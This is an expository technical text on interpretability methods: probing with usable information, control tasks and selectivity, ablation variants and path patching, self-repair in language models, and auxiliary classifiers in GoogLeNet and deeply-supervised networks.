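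The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. A larger family has a larger $\mathfrak{R}_N$, so a strong probe needs more data than a linear one for an equally reliable measurement.

The estimate above tends to be too high because it uses the same examples to fit the probe and to measure its loss. On held-out examples, an imperfectly fitted probe understates the usable information on average, because no member of the family can have an expected loss below $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$.

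A linear probe can fail even when the layer still contains information about the label. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

### Probing branches and the layer where they join

Alain and Bengio deliberately built a flawed network to test whether probes would reveal the problem. It classified MNIST digits and had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, which would normally make it too deep to train. They added a long skip connection around the first half of the layers, which gave the network two branches and allowed it to train. The loss fell as it should, but probes after 2,000 training steps showed that useful signal passed only through the skip connection and not through the bypassed layers, even though the weights in those layers were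 not zero.

One can apply the same approach to an Inception module by probing each branch and then the stacked output. How to interpret the difference between the probe results depends on how the branches are related. For example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent fair coin flips, one branch carries $a$, and every probe is linear.

| Label | Other branch carries | First branch alone | Other branch alone | Stacked output |
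|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| the pair $(a, b)$ | $b$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| whether $a$ and $b$ differ | $b$ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Probing the joined layer gives a better result than probing either branch when the branches carry different parts of the answer, but not when they carry copies. The last row is the earlier coin-flip example, where a layer with two ReLU units after the junction would raise the probe's result from 0 to 1 bit. A jump in the result at the joined layer means that the branches complement each other, while a jump one layer later can mean that the network has computed something from the two branches.

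Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide the calculation for measuring how much one representation adds to another. They fit one probe to a baseline alone and a second to the baseline joined with the representation under study, and subtract. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of two branches, the same subtraction gives

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_2 \to Y \mid h_1) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_1) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h_1, h_2).$$

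For the three rows of the table, this comes to 0, 1 and 0 bits. With four branches, one would measure each branch alone and again with the other three as the baseline. A branch that does well alone but adds nothing to the others duplicates information they already provide.

Hewitt and colleagues developed the method to compare layers at different depths, not parallel branches. They studied ELMo, a language model with a layer of fixed word vectors and two layers above it that use the rest of the sentence. The probes predicted coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. When the researchers fitted separate probes and subtracted the result for the word vectors, the gain was 0.20 bits for the first upper layer and 0.16 for the second. When they also gave the upper layers' probes the word vectors, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. So part of the apparent decline with depth came from losing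 information that the word vectors already held. Simple subtraction lowers a layer's score for this loss even if the layer holds everything the word vectors lack, and it would do the same to a specialized branch.

When a network concatenates its branch outputs, a linear probe on the result can set its weights on all but one branch to zero, so with enough data it does at least as well as a probe on the best branch. This is not guaranteed when the outputs are added, as in a residual network. If one path carries $a$ and the other carries $-a$, a probe can recover $a$ perfectly from either path but not from their sum, which is always zero.

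### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough capacity and labelled examples can learn a task from any activations that still identify the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to see how much of a probe's accuracy such learning could explain. Their main task was to predict each word's part-of-speech tag from a set of 45. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

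| Probe on ELMo's first upper layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, hardly helped, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did. But linear probes aren't always sufficient. When Hewitt and Liang tested how well probes could predict which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent and a bilinear one, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0. Some of the sentence structure seems to be present in a form that the simpler probe can't read. The stronger probe's selectivity was −0.7, so it was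 more accurate on the random version of the task than on the real one.

Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe predicted tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first upper layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing individual words. A linear probe on an untrained version of the upper layers was still 96.3 per cent accurate, but had a selectivity of 20.6, which supports the need to check selectivity as well as accuracy.

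The second layer's advantage in selectivity, though, comes from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent, and not from better tag prediction. Since the probe was the same type in both cases, the difference must come from the activations, which make individual words easier to recognize in one layer than in the other. This conflicts with the idea that accuracy on the control task is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection, based on a probe that prompts a language model. That probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. Low selectivity therefore leaves open, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says, whether the probe used the property of interest or something else.

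A control task is most useful when it tests for the shortcut that a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example with activations from a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The probes predict whether transplanting such an activation into another run leads the model to succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. The control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure (0.5 for guessing). All 50 probes in its main comparison beat this control, on average by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain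 their performance.

### Layers and modules in transformers

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which are stacks of residual blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feedforward module, which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. The modules therefore resemble branches that join in the stream at each addition.

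Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for two properties of words: the base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and the inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes read the inflection with about 0.9 accuracy or higher in nearly every layer, and selectivity was around 0.4 to 0.6. The base form was easy to read in early layers and harder in deeper ones. In the middle layers, probes on the residual stream identified it with about 0.6 to 0.9 accuracy, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for probes on the attention outputs. This gap is unsurprising because the stream still contains what earlier blocks added, while an attention output is only the latest addition. A conditional probe would better test what attention contributes.

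Selectivity for the base form was near zero, which Li and Subramani attribute to surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that a word's spelling almost determines its base form, so the real task, like the control task, mostly requires a probe to identify the word and output its memorized label. Accuracy on the two tasks would then be similar even if the layer represented every word perfectly.

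In a much larger comparison, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 linear probes at eight places in each block of 15 image models and nine language models. For the language models, average accuracy over 24 text classification tasks was higher at a normalization step about 60 per cent of the way through the network than in the residual stream after the last block, the usual choice. The normalization step rescales the stream between attention and the feedforward module.

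| Model | Stream, last block (%) | Stream, 60% depth (%) | Normalization, 60% depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Rescaling the activations at a position can't add information about the label, so the improvement over the stream probably comes from the form of the activations. On average, this one location recovered 86 per cent of the improvement from the best location in each model. That figure is somewhat optimistic because Odonnat and colleagues identified the best locations by test accuracy and chose the 60 per cent rule after seeing the same results.

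For the image models, the best place to probe was most often inside the feedforward module, just after its activation function. This location came first in 64.8 per cent of the 270 combinations of model and data set, compared with 5.9 per cent for the residual stream. The number of features matters here too, because this part of the module is generally wider than the stream. The module then applies a linear map down to the stream's width, and any linear probe on the map's output is equivalent to a linear probe on the wider activations. With enough data, the best linear probe on the wider activations therefore can't do worse than the best one on the map's output.

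These results also show that separability does not always rise with depth. Alain and Bengio probed networks for the same classes the networks had learned to predict, whereas a pretrained model's training task usually differs from the probe's. Odonnat and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by probing an image model before and after further training on the probe's task. On images that differed strongly from the original training data, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before the further training and rose steadily towards the last layer after it.

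The best depth also depends on the label. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects several layers and feeds them to one linear classifier. In a speech model, it selected layers 0 to 3 for detecting fake speech and layers 5 to 8 for recognizing emotions. Using these layers instead of the last one raised accuracy from 90.9 to 98.8 per cent for fake speech and from 37.8 to 69.1 per cent for emotions. Another experiment, on recognizing car models with a frozen image network, controlled for the extra features that several layers provide. Accuracy was 49.4 per cent with the last layer, 50.1 with the last three and 60.1 with three selected layers.

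Batra and colleagues also suggest that models trained on large and varied data keep useful information in earlier layers. The layers their method selected only partly support this. They say that the method favours early to middle layers in DINOv2, an image model trained on 142 million images, but for the car data it picked layers 11, 10 and 7 of a network with layers numbered 0 to 11.

### Readable properties that the task did not need

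High accuracy and selectivity still don't show that a network uses a property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help a network with this task. They then froze the networks and fitted probes to predict the tense of new sentences.

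The probe was 82.8 per cent accurate on one of the networks, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and 82.9 per cent accurate on the same kind of network trained on equally many ordinary pairs. The probes for singular and plural nouns gave similar results. The probe's training and test sentences shared no words that would have let it find the answer by memorization.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network on the full data set with random word vectors, the tense probe's accuracy dropped from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, which is still above chance. They also built artificial data in which a property was pure noise with respect to the task, and probes recovered it from the trained networks with accuracy well above chance.

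Training doesn't necessarily remove information about a property that doesn't help reduce the loss, and a trunk can carry that information through many layers without any head depending on it. Ablation can test whether an output depends on the property by changing the network and measuring the effect on the output.

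## Ablation: what the outputs depend on

Researchers use the word "ablation" for two experiments. In a removal experiment, they delete or overwrite a component of a trained network, leave the other weights alone and run the network again. This measures what that network's outputs depend on. In a retraining experiment, they train a new network without a particular branch, head or loss to see whether it can learn to do as well without the missing part.

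Deleting a component after training and retraining without it can give opposite results. No connection leads from GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers to its main output, so deleting them after training leaves every main prediction unchanged. Their losses may still have shaped the trunk, and measuring how much requires retraining without those losses. Deleting a layer from a trained network can ruin its performance because the later layers have adapted to that layer's output, but a network trained without the layer may perform as well as the original.

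Retraining is also slower, because each variant takes a full training run, and noisier, because two runs of the same design differ a little if they start from different random weights. A small gap between two single runs is therefore weak evidence.

### What replaces the removed part

When an experimenter removes a component, the later layers still need an input of the same size, so something has to replace the component's output. The simplest replacement is zero, but many components have an average output far from zero, and the later layers were trained with that constant offset. Zeroing removes the offset along with the information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore push later components away from their usual activations. With zero ablation, the paper's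 reduced models had to keep more components to perform well.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which preserves the offset. But the average may be an unusual output. For example, a component that outputs either 4 or 6 never outputs 5. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on another random input. That output is realistic by itself, but the rest of the network is processing a different input, and the combination may never occur naturally. The substituted output can also introduce misleading information. Because the result varies with the input chosen, experimenters average the results over several inputs.

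A fourth option is to search for the least harmful constant, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls optimal ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent to minimize the loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so if the search succeeds, neither can give a lower loss on the same data.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a common scale. Take a prompt $x$ and a matched prompt $x'$ of the opposite class, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the component's activations $a(x)$ and $a(x')$, and let $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then gives a dose of

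$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the activation of the opposite class. For example, if a component outputs 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false version, doses of +1, 0 and −1 on the true statement give 6, 5 and 4.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
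|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation from the false statement | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |

Zeroing here produces a "false" signal five times as far from the midpoint as that of a real false statement, rather than removing the signal. Replacing activations with the mean isn't always neutral either. If another pair has activations of 5.4 and 5.2, replacing both with the overall mean of 5 gives doses of −3 and +3, because the formula divides by the small difference between the original activations.

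Most language models further complicate ablation by dividing the residual stream by a measure of its overall size just before computing the logits. An ablation that shrinks the stream therefore enlarges everything left in it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this for one attention head in a small language model, using the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct logit. (Attention heads are the parallel units inside an attention module. Despite their name, they are branches in the terms used here.) Zeroing the head lowered the divisor on all of these tokens, mean ablation lowered it on 98.75 per cent, and resampling lowered it on 90.66 per cent. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

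### Following one path, removing one property

Overwriting a component also changes everything downstream of it. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to the correct class's logit, and a later component reads that contribution and subtracts 0.7. Zeroing the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, call this 0.3 drop the total effect. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs, which here is a drop of 1.0.

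Path patching, the subject of *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), isolates one such route. To measure the path from component $A$ through component $B$ to the output, one can proceed as follows in a residual network:

1. Run the network on the input $x$ and on another input $x'$, and save the activations.
2. Compute $B$'s output again for $x$, but swap only $A$'s contribution to its input, from $h_B$ to $h_B - a(x) + a(x')$. Everything else between $A$ and $B$ keeps its value from $x$.
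3. Run the network on $x$ with $A$ unchanged and $B$'s output set to the result of step 2. Let the layers after $B$ respond, and measure the change in the output.

In a network with several output heads, the same procedure can show whether a branch affects a given head directly or only through later layers.

Amnesic probing removes a property from a layer and leaves the components in place. It tests a probe's finding: if a probe can read tense from a layer, does the output depend on tense? For a property with two values, one can fit a linear probe with weight vector $w$ and delete the part of each activation that lies along it:

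$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The property may still be predictable from other directions, so one fits a new probe to $h'$ and repeats the deletion until a new probe does no better than chance. The remaining layers then process the altered activations. Deleting the same number of random directions gives a baseline for the damage caused by deletion itself.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this kind of test to the language model BERT, for instance by removing part-of-speech information from its representations and measuring the effect on word prediction. The paper found that high probing accuracy did not mean that the model used the property for its main task. The same test would suit Ravichander and colleagues' networks, which preserved tense although it was no use for their task.

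The test has two weaknesses. Deleting a direction also deletes any other property that lies along it, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the network used the property of interest. The test also leaves in place any information that a linear probe can't detect. In the earlier example of two coin flips, if a layer passes on $a$ and $b$, a linear probe finds no direction to delete for the label "do they differ", yet a head with a hidden layer can compute that label perfectly.

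### Branches against heads

Removing components one at a time can completely miss an output's dependence on them. Suppose a network has two branches, A and B, that rejoin before two output heads, and removal experiments give these accuracies.

| Branches present | Head 1 (%) | Head 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 70 |
| B only | 78 | 50 |
| A only | 78 | 70 |
| neither | 40 | 50 |

Head 2 depends on A and not on B. Removing either branch alone lowers Head 1's performance by 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 40. The branches share a function that either can perform almost fully alone, so removing only one doesn't reveal how much Head 1 depends on that function.

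Write $\delta_M$ for the loss of accuracy after removing the set $M$. The interaction between the two branches is

$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B,$$

which is 40 − 2 − 2 = 36 for Head 1 and 20 − 20 − 0 = 0 for Head 2. Put differently, removing B costs Head 1 only 2 points while A is present and 38 points once A is gone.

The interaction can also be negative. If Head 1 needed both branches, removing either or both might leave it at 40 per cent. The single effects would add up to 80 points, but the joint effect would be only 40. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares these cases to logical gates. Removing one of two connections has little effect in an OR gate, while in an AND gate it does about as much damage as removing both.

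Accuracy can show an interaction between branches even when they contribute independently to the logits. Suppose the correct class leads its rival by a margin of −1 + 3 + 3 = 5 logits, with 3 from each of two branches. Removing one branch leaves a margin of 2, so the answer is still right. Removing both leaves −1, so the answer is wrong. Each removal lowers the margin by 3, but only the second changes the accuracy. The logits are therefore worth checking before concluding that two branches are redundant.

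*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small where the interaction does appear in the logits. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". In the intact model, the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 2.57 on average. Removing the three attention heads that contribute most directly to the right name changes this margin by only 0.28. Earlier work had identified eight other heads as backups for these three. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

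Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network. GoogLeNet's nine modules have 36 branches, which gives 630 pairs but almost 69 billion subsets. Gong and his co-workers instead remove one chosen set and measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other component, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of components. On GPT-2 small, this ranking separated the known backups from other attention heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model. It worked only when the right three attention heads were removed. When other sets of three that did similar damage were removed, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. Gong and his co-workers also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component on every measure that tests components one at a time in the intact network.

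This kind of search does not find a backup for every function. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, deleted them and repeated the search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing in any of the models, possibly because the deleted circuits, chosen to reproduce at least 85 per cent of the behaviour, already contained the backups.

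### Residual networks as many paths

Residual networks gave early evidence that a trained network can lose a component without much harm. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, start from the fact that an input can pass either through or around each block. If the blocks were linear, with matrices $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, three of them would compute

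$$(I + R_3)(I + R_2)(I + R_1) = I + R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_2R_1 + R_3R_1 + R_3R_2 + R_3R_2R_1$$

applied to the input. Each of the eight terms is one path, and $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. Deleting block 2 removes the four terms that contain $R_2$ and leaves the other four intact. A network without skip connections has only the last term, so deleting any layer breaks its only path. Real blocks are nonlinear, and their outputs don't split into a sum of separate paths in this way, so the picture is a guide and not an exact description.

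The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a 110-layer residual network of 54 blocks. They deleted one block at a time from the trained network but kept its skip connection, which is equivalent to setting the block's correction to zero. The error hardly changed for most blocks and rose modestly for the few that shrink the image grid. In a 15-layer VGG-type network, which has no skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting blocks from a 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet had much the same effect as in the 110-layer one.

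Deleting more blocks raised the error smoothly, as did swapping more blocks that produce grids of the same size. With ten blocks deleted, the error was still around 20 per cent, although only $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths remained, or about one in a thousand. (The paper's figure of one in a million is a slip.) Veit and colleagues compare this with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that vote. An ensemble's performance also degrades gradually as it loses members.

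Deleting any block removes exactly half of the paths, yet some blocks matter more than others, so the number of paths cannot fully explain the resilience. Part of it may come from the small size of the corrections. If a block changes its input only slightly, the next block receives almost the same activations when that block is deleted. In VGG, deleting a layer gives the next layer an input quite unlike its usual one.

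The same work measured which paths carry the gradient during training. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so more than 95 per cent of the paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To measure the gradient along a path of a given length, the researchers picked that many blocks at random in the backward pass and sent the gradient through them and around the others. The size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially with path length. When they multiplied it by the number of paths of each length, they found that most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

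*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) approached the question by retraining. It replaced the single correction in each block with several parallel ones and used far fewer layers, keeping the number of weights at 1.7 million. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten parallel corrections per block had an error of 6.42 per cent, close to the 6.37 per cent of a 110-layer residual network. An 8-layer network with 23 corrections per block was worse, at 7.37 per cent. So a network doesn't need great depth to reach this accuracy, but we can't tell from the comparison which paths the 110-layer network depends on.

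### Self-repair in language models

In the residual networks, a deleted block's contribution might not have been needed. In language models, McGrath and his co-workers found that the contributions of later layers change after an ablation in a way that offsets the damage, an effect called self-repair.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. It replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. It also calculated each layer's direct effect on that logit by applying the model's final linear map to the layer's output alone. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, although one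 would expect a drop at least that large because the layer's output also feeds later layers.

Two changes accounted for the difference. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 raised the direct effect of attention layer 20. Some late feedforward layers, which lower the top token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Dropout, an earlier suggested explanation for self-repair, can't be a necessary cause because this model was trained without it.

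Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text, with a million tokens for most of their models. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete, although removing a head sometimes raised the correct logit. The amount of repair varied so much from token to token that, for some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the result of removing them.

Part of the repair came from the division before the logits. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation, $S'$ the divisor after it and $D$ the direct effect of the ablated attention head, and nothing else responds, then replacing the head's output with zero changes the logit by

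$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,D,$$

where $\ell$ is the original logit. Take a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a divisor that shrinks just enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the loss. On average, this mechanism made up for about 30 per cent of the direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication.

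Small groups of neurons accounted for another part of the self-repair. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last feedforward layer often made up for a tenth or more of one attention head's direct effect. Many of these neurons counteracted the head's contribution in the intact model and did so less after the ablation. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt, and the two researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

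Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their account nothing switches on after an ablation, because later components respond to the ablated one all the time, in proportion to its signal. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, varied the dose $\lambda$ on the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, and measured the contribution $E$ of 81 later units. A straight line,

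$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

described the response between −1 and +1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted two held-out doses well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit's contribution rises as the signal weakens.

This also suggests how dormant backups could work. If $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the unit contributes nothing at the normal dose of +1 and 0.5 at a dose of 0. Removing only that unit from the intact model has no effect because the two terms cancel, although the unit responds to the signal throughout. However, the claim is broader than the evidence, which covers one task, one position in the prompt, and only units whose weights already pointed to words for truth or falsity. The change in scale explained at most 4.5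 per cent of the response here, far less than Rushing and Nanda found. This is not surprising, because swapping a neuron's activation for its value on a matched statement need not shrink the residual stream.

Intact models do show opposition of this kind. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, the contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it could make the next layer add something in the same direction as the missing contribution. The next layer's response changed almost linearly with the size of the contribution. The opposition was absent early in training and grew later, so it isn't built into the architecture.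 Patrawala and colleagues caution that the response to full removal may have a separate cause.

The amount of repair depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order, on the task with Mary and John. They zeroed the attention heads that retrieve the right name until the lost direct contribution came to 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained missing at the output.

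Much of the difference came from attention heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. In the intact small model, these heads subtracted about 1.1 logits, and much of that subtraction disappeared when the retrieved signal weakened. In the large model they subtracted only about 0.2, so losing that subtraction could compensate for less. Other attention heads offset about 80 per cent of the remaining loss in the small model and 9 per cent in the large one.

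These results don't establish that self-repair generally fades with model size. McGrath and colleagues found 70 per cent restored in a 7-billion-parameter model, although they ablated whole layers on a different task and resampled activations instead of zeroing them. Still, the Pythia results show that the same removal experiment can understate a component's contribution much more in one model than in another. Self-repair also occurs without complete removal. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten attention heads in the smallest model to 4-bit precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output margin fell by only 0.54.

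## What auxiliary classifiers do to training

Auxiliary classifiers can improve a network's main output only by affecting training. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the benefit. One is that the extra losses strengthen the gradients that reach layers far from the output. The other is that they act as regularization, restricting the network in a way that helps it on new examples, even if it fits its training examples no better.

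### GoogLeNet's two side networks

The two classifiers read the outputs of the third and sixth Inception modules, nine and fifteen layers into the 22-layer network. Both outputs are 14 × 14 grids, with 512 and 528 channels. Each classifier then applies:

1. average pooling over 5×5 patches in steps of three, which leaves a 4 × 4 grid;
2. 128 filters of size 1×1 with ReLU, for 2,048 activations in all;
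3. a fully connected layer of 1,024 ReLU units;
4. dropout of 70 per cent of those units;
5. a linear layer and a softmax over the 1,000 classes.

GoogLeNet's two auxiliary classifiers have about 3.2 million weights each. Together they have almost as many weights as the rest of the network, which has roughly 6.8 million. The designers discard them after training, so they don't add to the resources needed to run the network.

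Szegedy and colleagues gave three reasons for adding auxiliary classifiers. Shallower networks already did well on the same task, so the middle layers of a deep network should produce features that separate the classes, and a classifier placed there would encourage this. The extra losses would also combat vanishing gradients and provide regularization.

Vanishing gradients arise because the backward pass multiplies the gradient by one matrix per layer. Suppose each multiplication shrinks it to 0.7 of its length. The gradient from the main output passes through 21 layers to reach the first layer's activations and keeps 0.06 per cent of its length. The gradient from the lower auxiliary classifier passes through only 11 layers, three in the classifier and eight in the trunk, and keeps 2 per cent. If both gradients start out equally long, the auxiliary one arrives more than ten times as long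 as the main one, even with its loss weight of 0.3. With a shrinkage factor of 0.95, it arrives only half as long as the main one. The shorter route therefore matters much more in a network that shrinks gradients strongly.

Szegedy and his co-workers report that the auxiliary classifiers gave a small benefit in later control experiments, around 0.5 per cent, and that one of the two was enough to achieve it.

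### A companion loss at every hidden layer

In the same year, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, went further and attached a classifier to every hidden layer. They used either softmax classifiers or support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with a loss that reaches zero once the correct class outscores every other by a fixed margin. With $w_m$ for the weights of the classifier on layer $m$ and $L_m$ for its loss, training minimized

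$$\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 + L_{\text{main}} + \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \alpha_m \big[\lVert w_m\rVert^2 + L_m - \gamma\big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The squared lengths penalize large classifier weights. The threshold $\gamma$ makes each companion loss, as the paper calls it, a demand for adequate features only. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the companion term for some layer falls from 0.8 to 0.5, its gradient disappears, and the layer then trains on the remaining losses alone. Lee and his co-workers could also reduce $\alpha_m$ steadily towards zero over training. GoogLeNet's auxiliary losses, by contrast, had a fixed weight and no threshold.

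Learning good features in early layers might make the features in the final layers worse. The paper partly addresses this concern by arguing that if layer $m$ meets its threshold, some setting of the later layers meets it too, because they can copy layer $m$. This guarantees that the final layer can meet the threshold, but it doesn't rule out that a network without the companion losses could have found a better final layer.

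The experiments produced the best results published at the time on four image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also gave some support to both explanations. In one comparison, training error came close to zero with and without the companion losses, but test error was clearly lower with them, as expected from regularization. Training also converged faster with them, which fits the gradient account. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective conference talk, reported a 26 per cent gain on MNIST with only 500 training examples, and larger gradients throughout the network.

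*Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) built on the gradient explanation. It used a gradient-based rule to decide which layers should receive an auxiliary classifier, instead of attaching one to every layer.

### The Inception v3 tests

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, the paper that introduced Inception v3, reported three observations that count against the gradient account:

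- Networks with and without the auxiliary head followed virtually identical training curves until both had reached high accuracy. Only near the end did the network with the head pull ahead, to a slightly higher plateau.
- Removing the lower of the two auxiliary classifiers did not reduce the final quality of the network.
- The main classifier did better when the auxiliary head contained dropout or batch normalization, which rescales activations using their mean and variance over a batch of training examples.

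If the auxiliary loss mainly compensated for weak gradients, its benefit should appear early, while the first layers still have most of their learning to do. The lower classifier should also matter most, because it has the shortest route to those layers. The paper concluded that the original idea, that these classifiers help low-level features develop, was most likely wrong, and proposed that they act as regularizers.

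A short calculation shows how an auxiliary loss could have its main influence late in training. For cross-entropy with two classes, the size of each entry of the gradient at the logits is one minus the probability of the correct class. At the start, both heads give that class a probability of about 0.5, so after weighting by 0.3, the auxiliary gradient is less than a third as long as the main one. Suppose that later the main head gives the correct class 0.99 on training examples and the auxiliary head gives it 0.8. The entries are then 0.01 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the auxiliary gradient is six times as long. Many settings of the trunk may fit the training labels almost equally well by this stage, and the auxiliary loss can steer training towards those whose middle layers also separate the classes. (The calculation ignores how each head transforms its gradient on the way to the trunk.)

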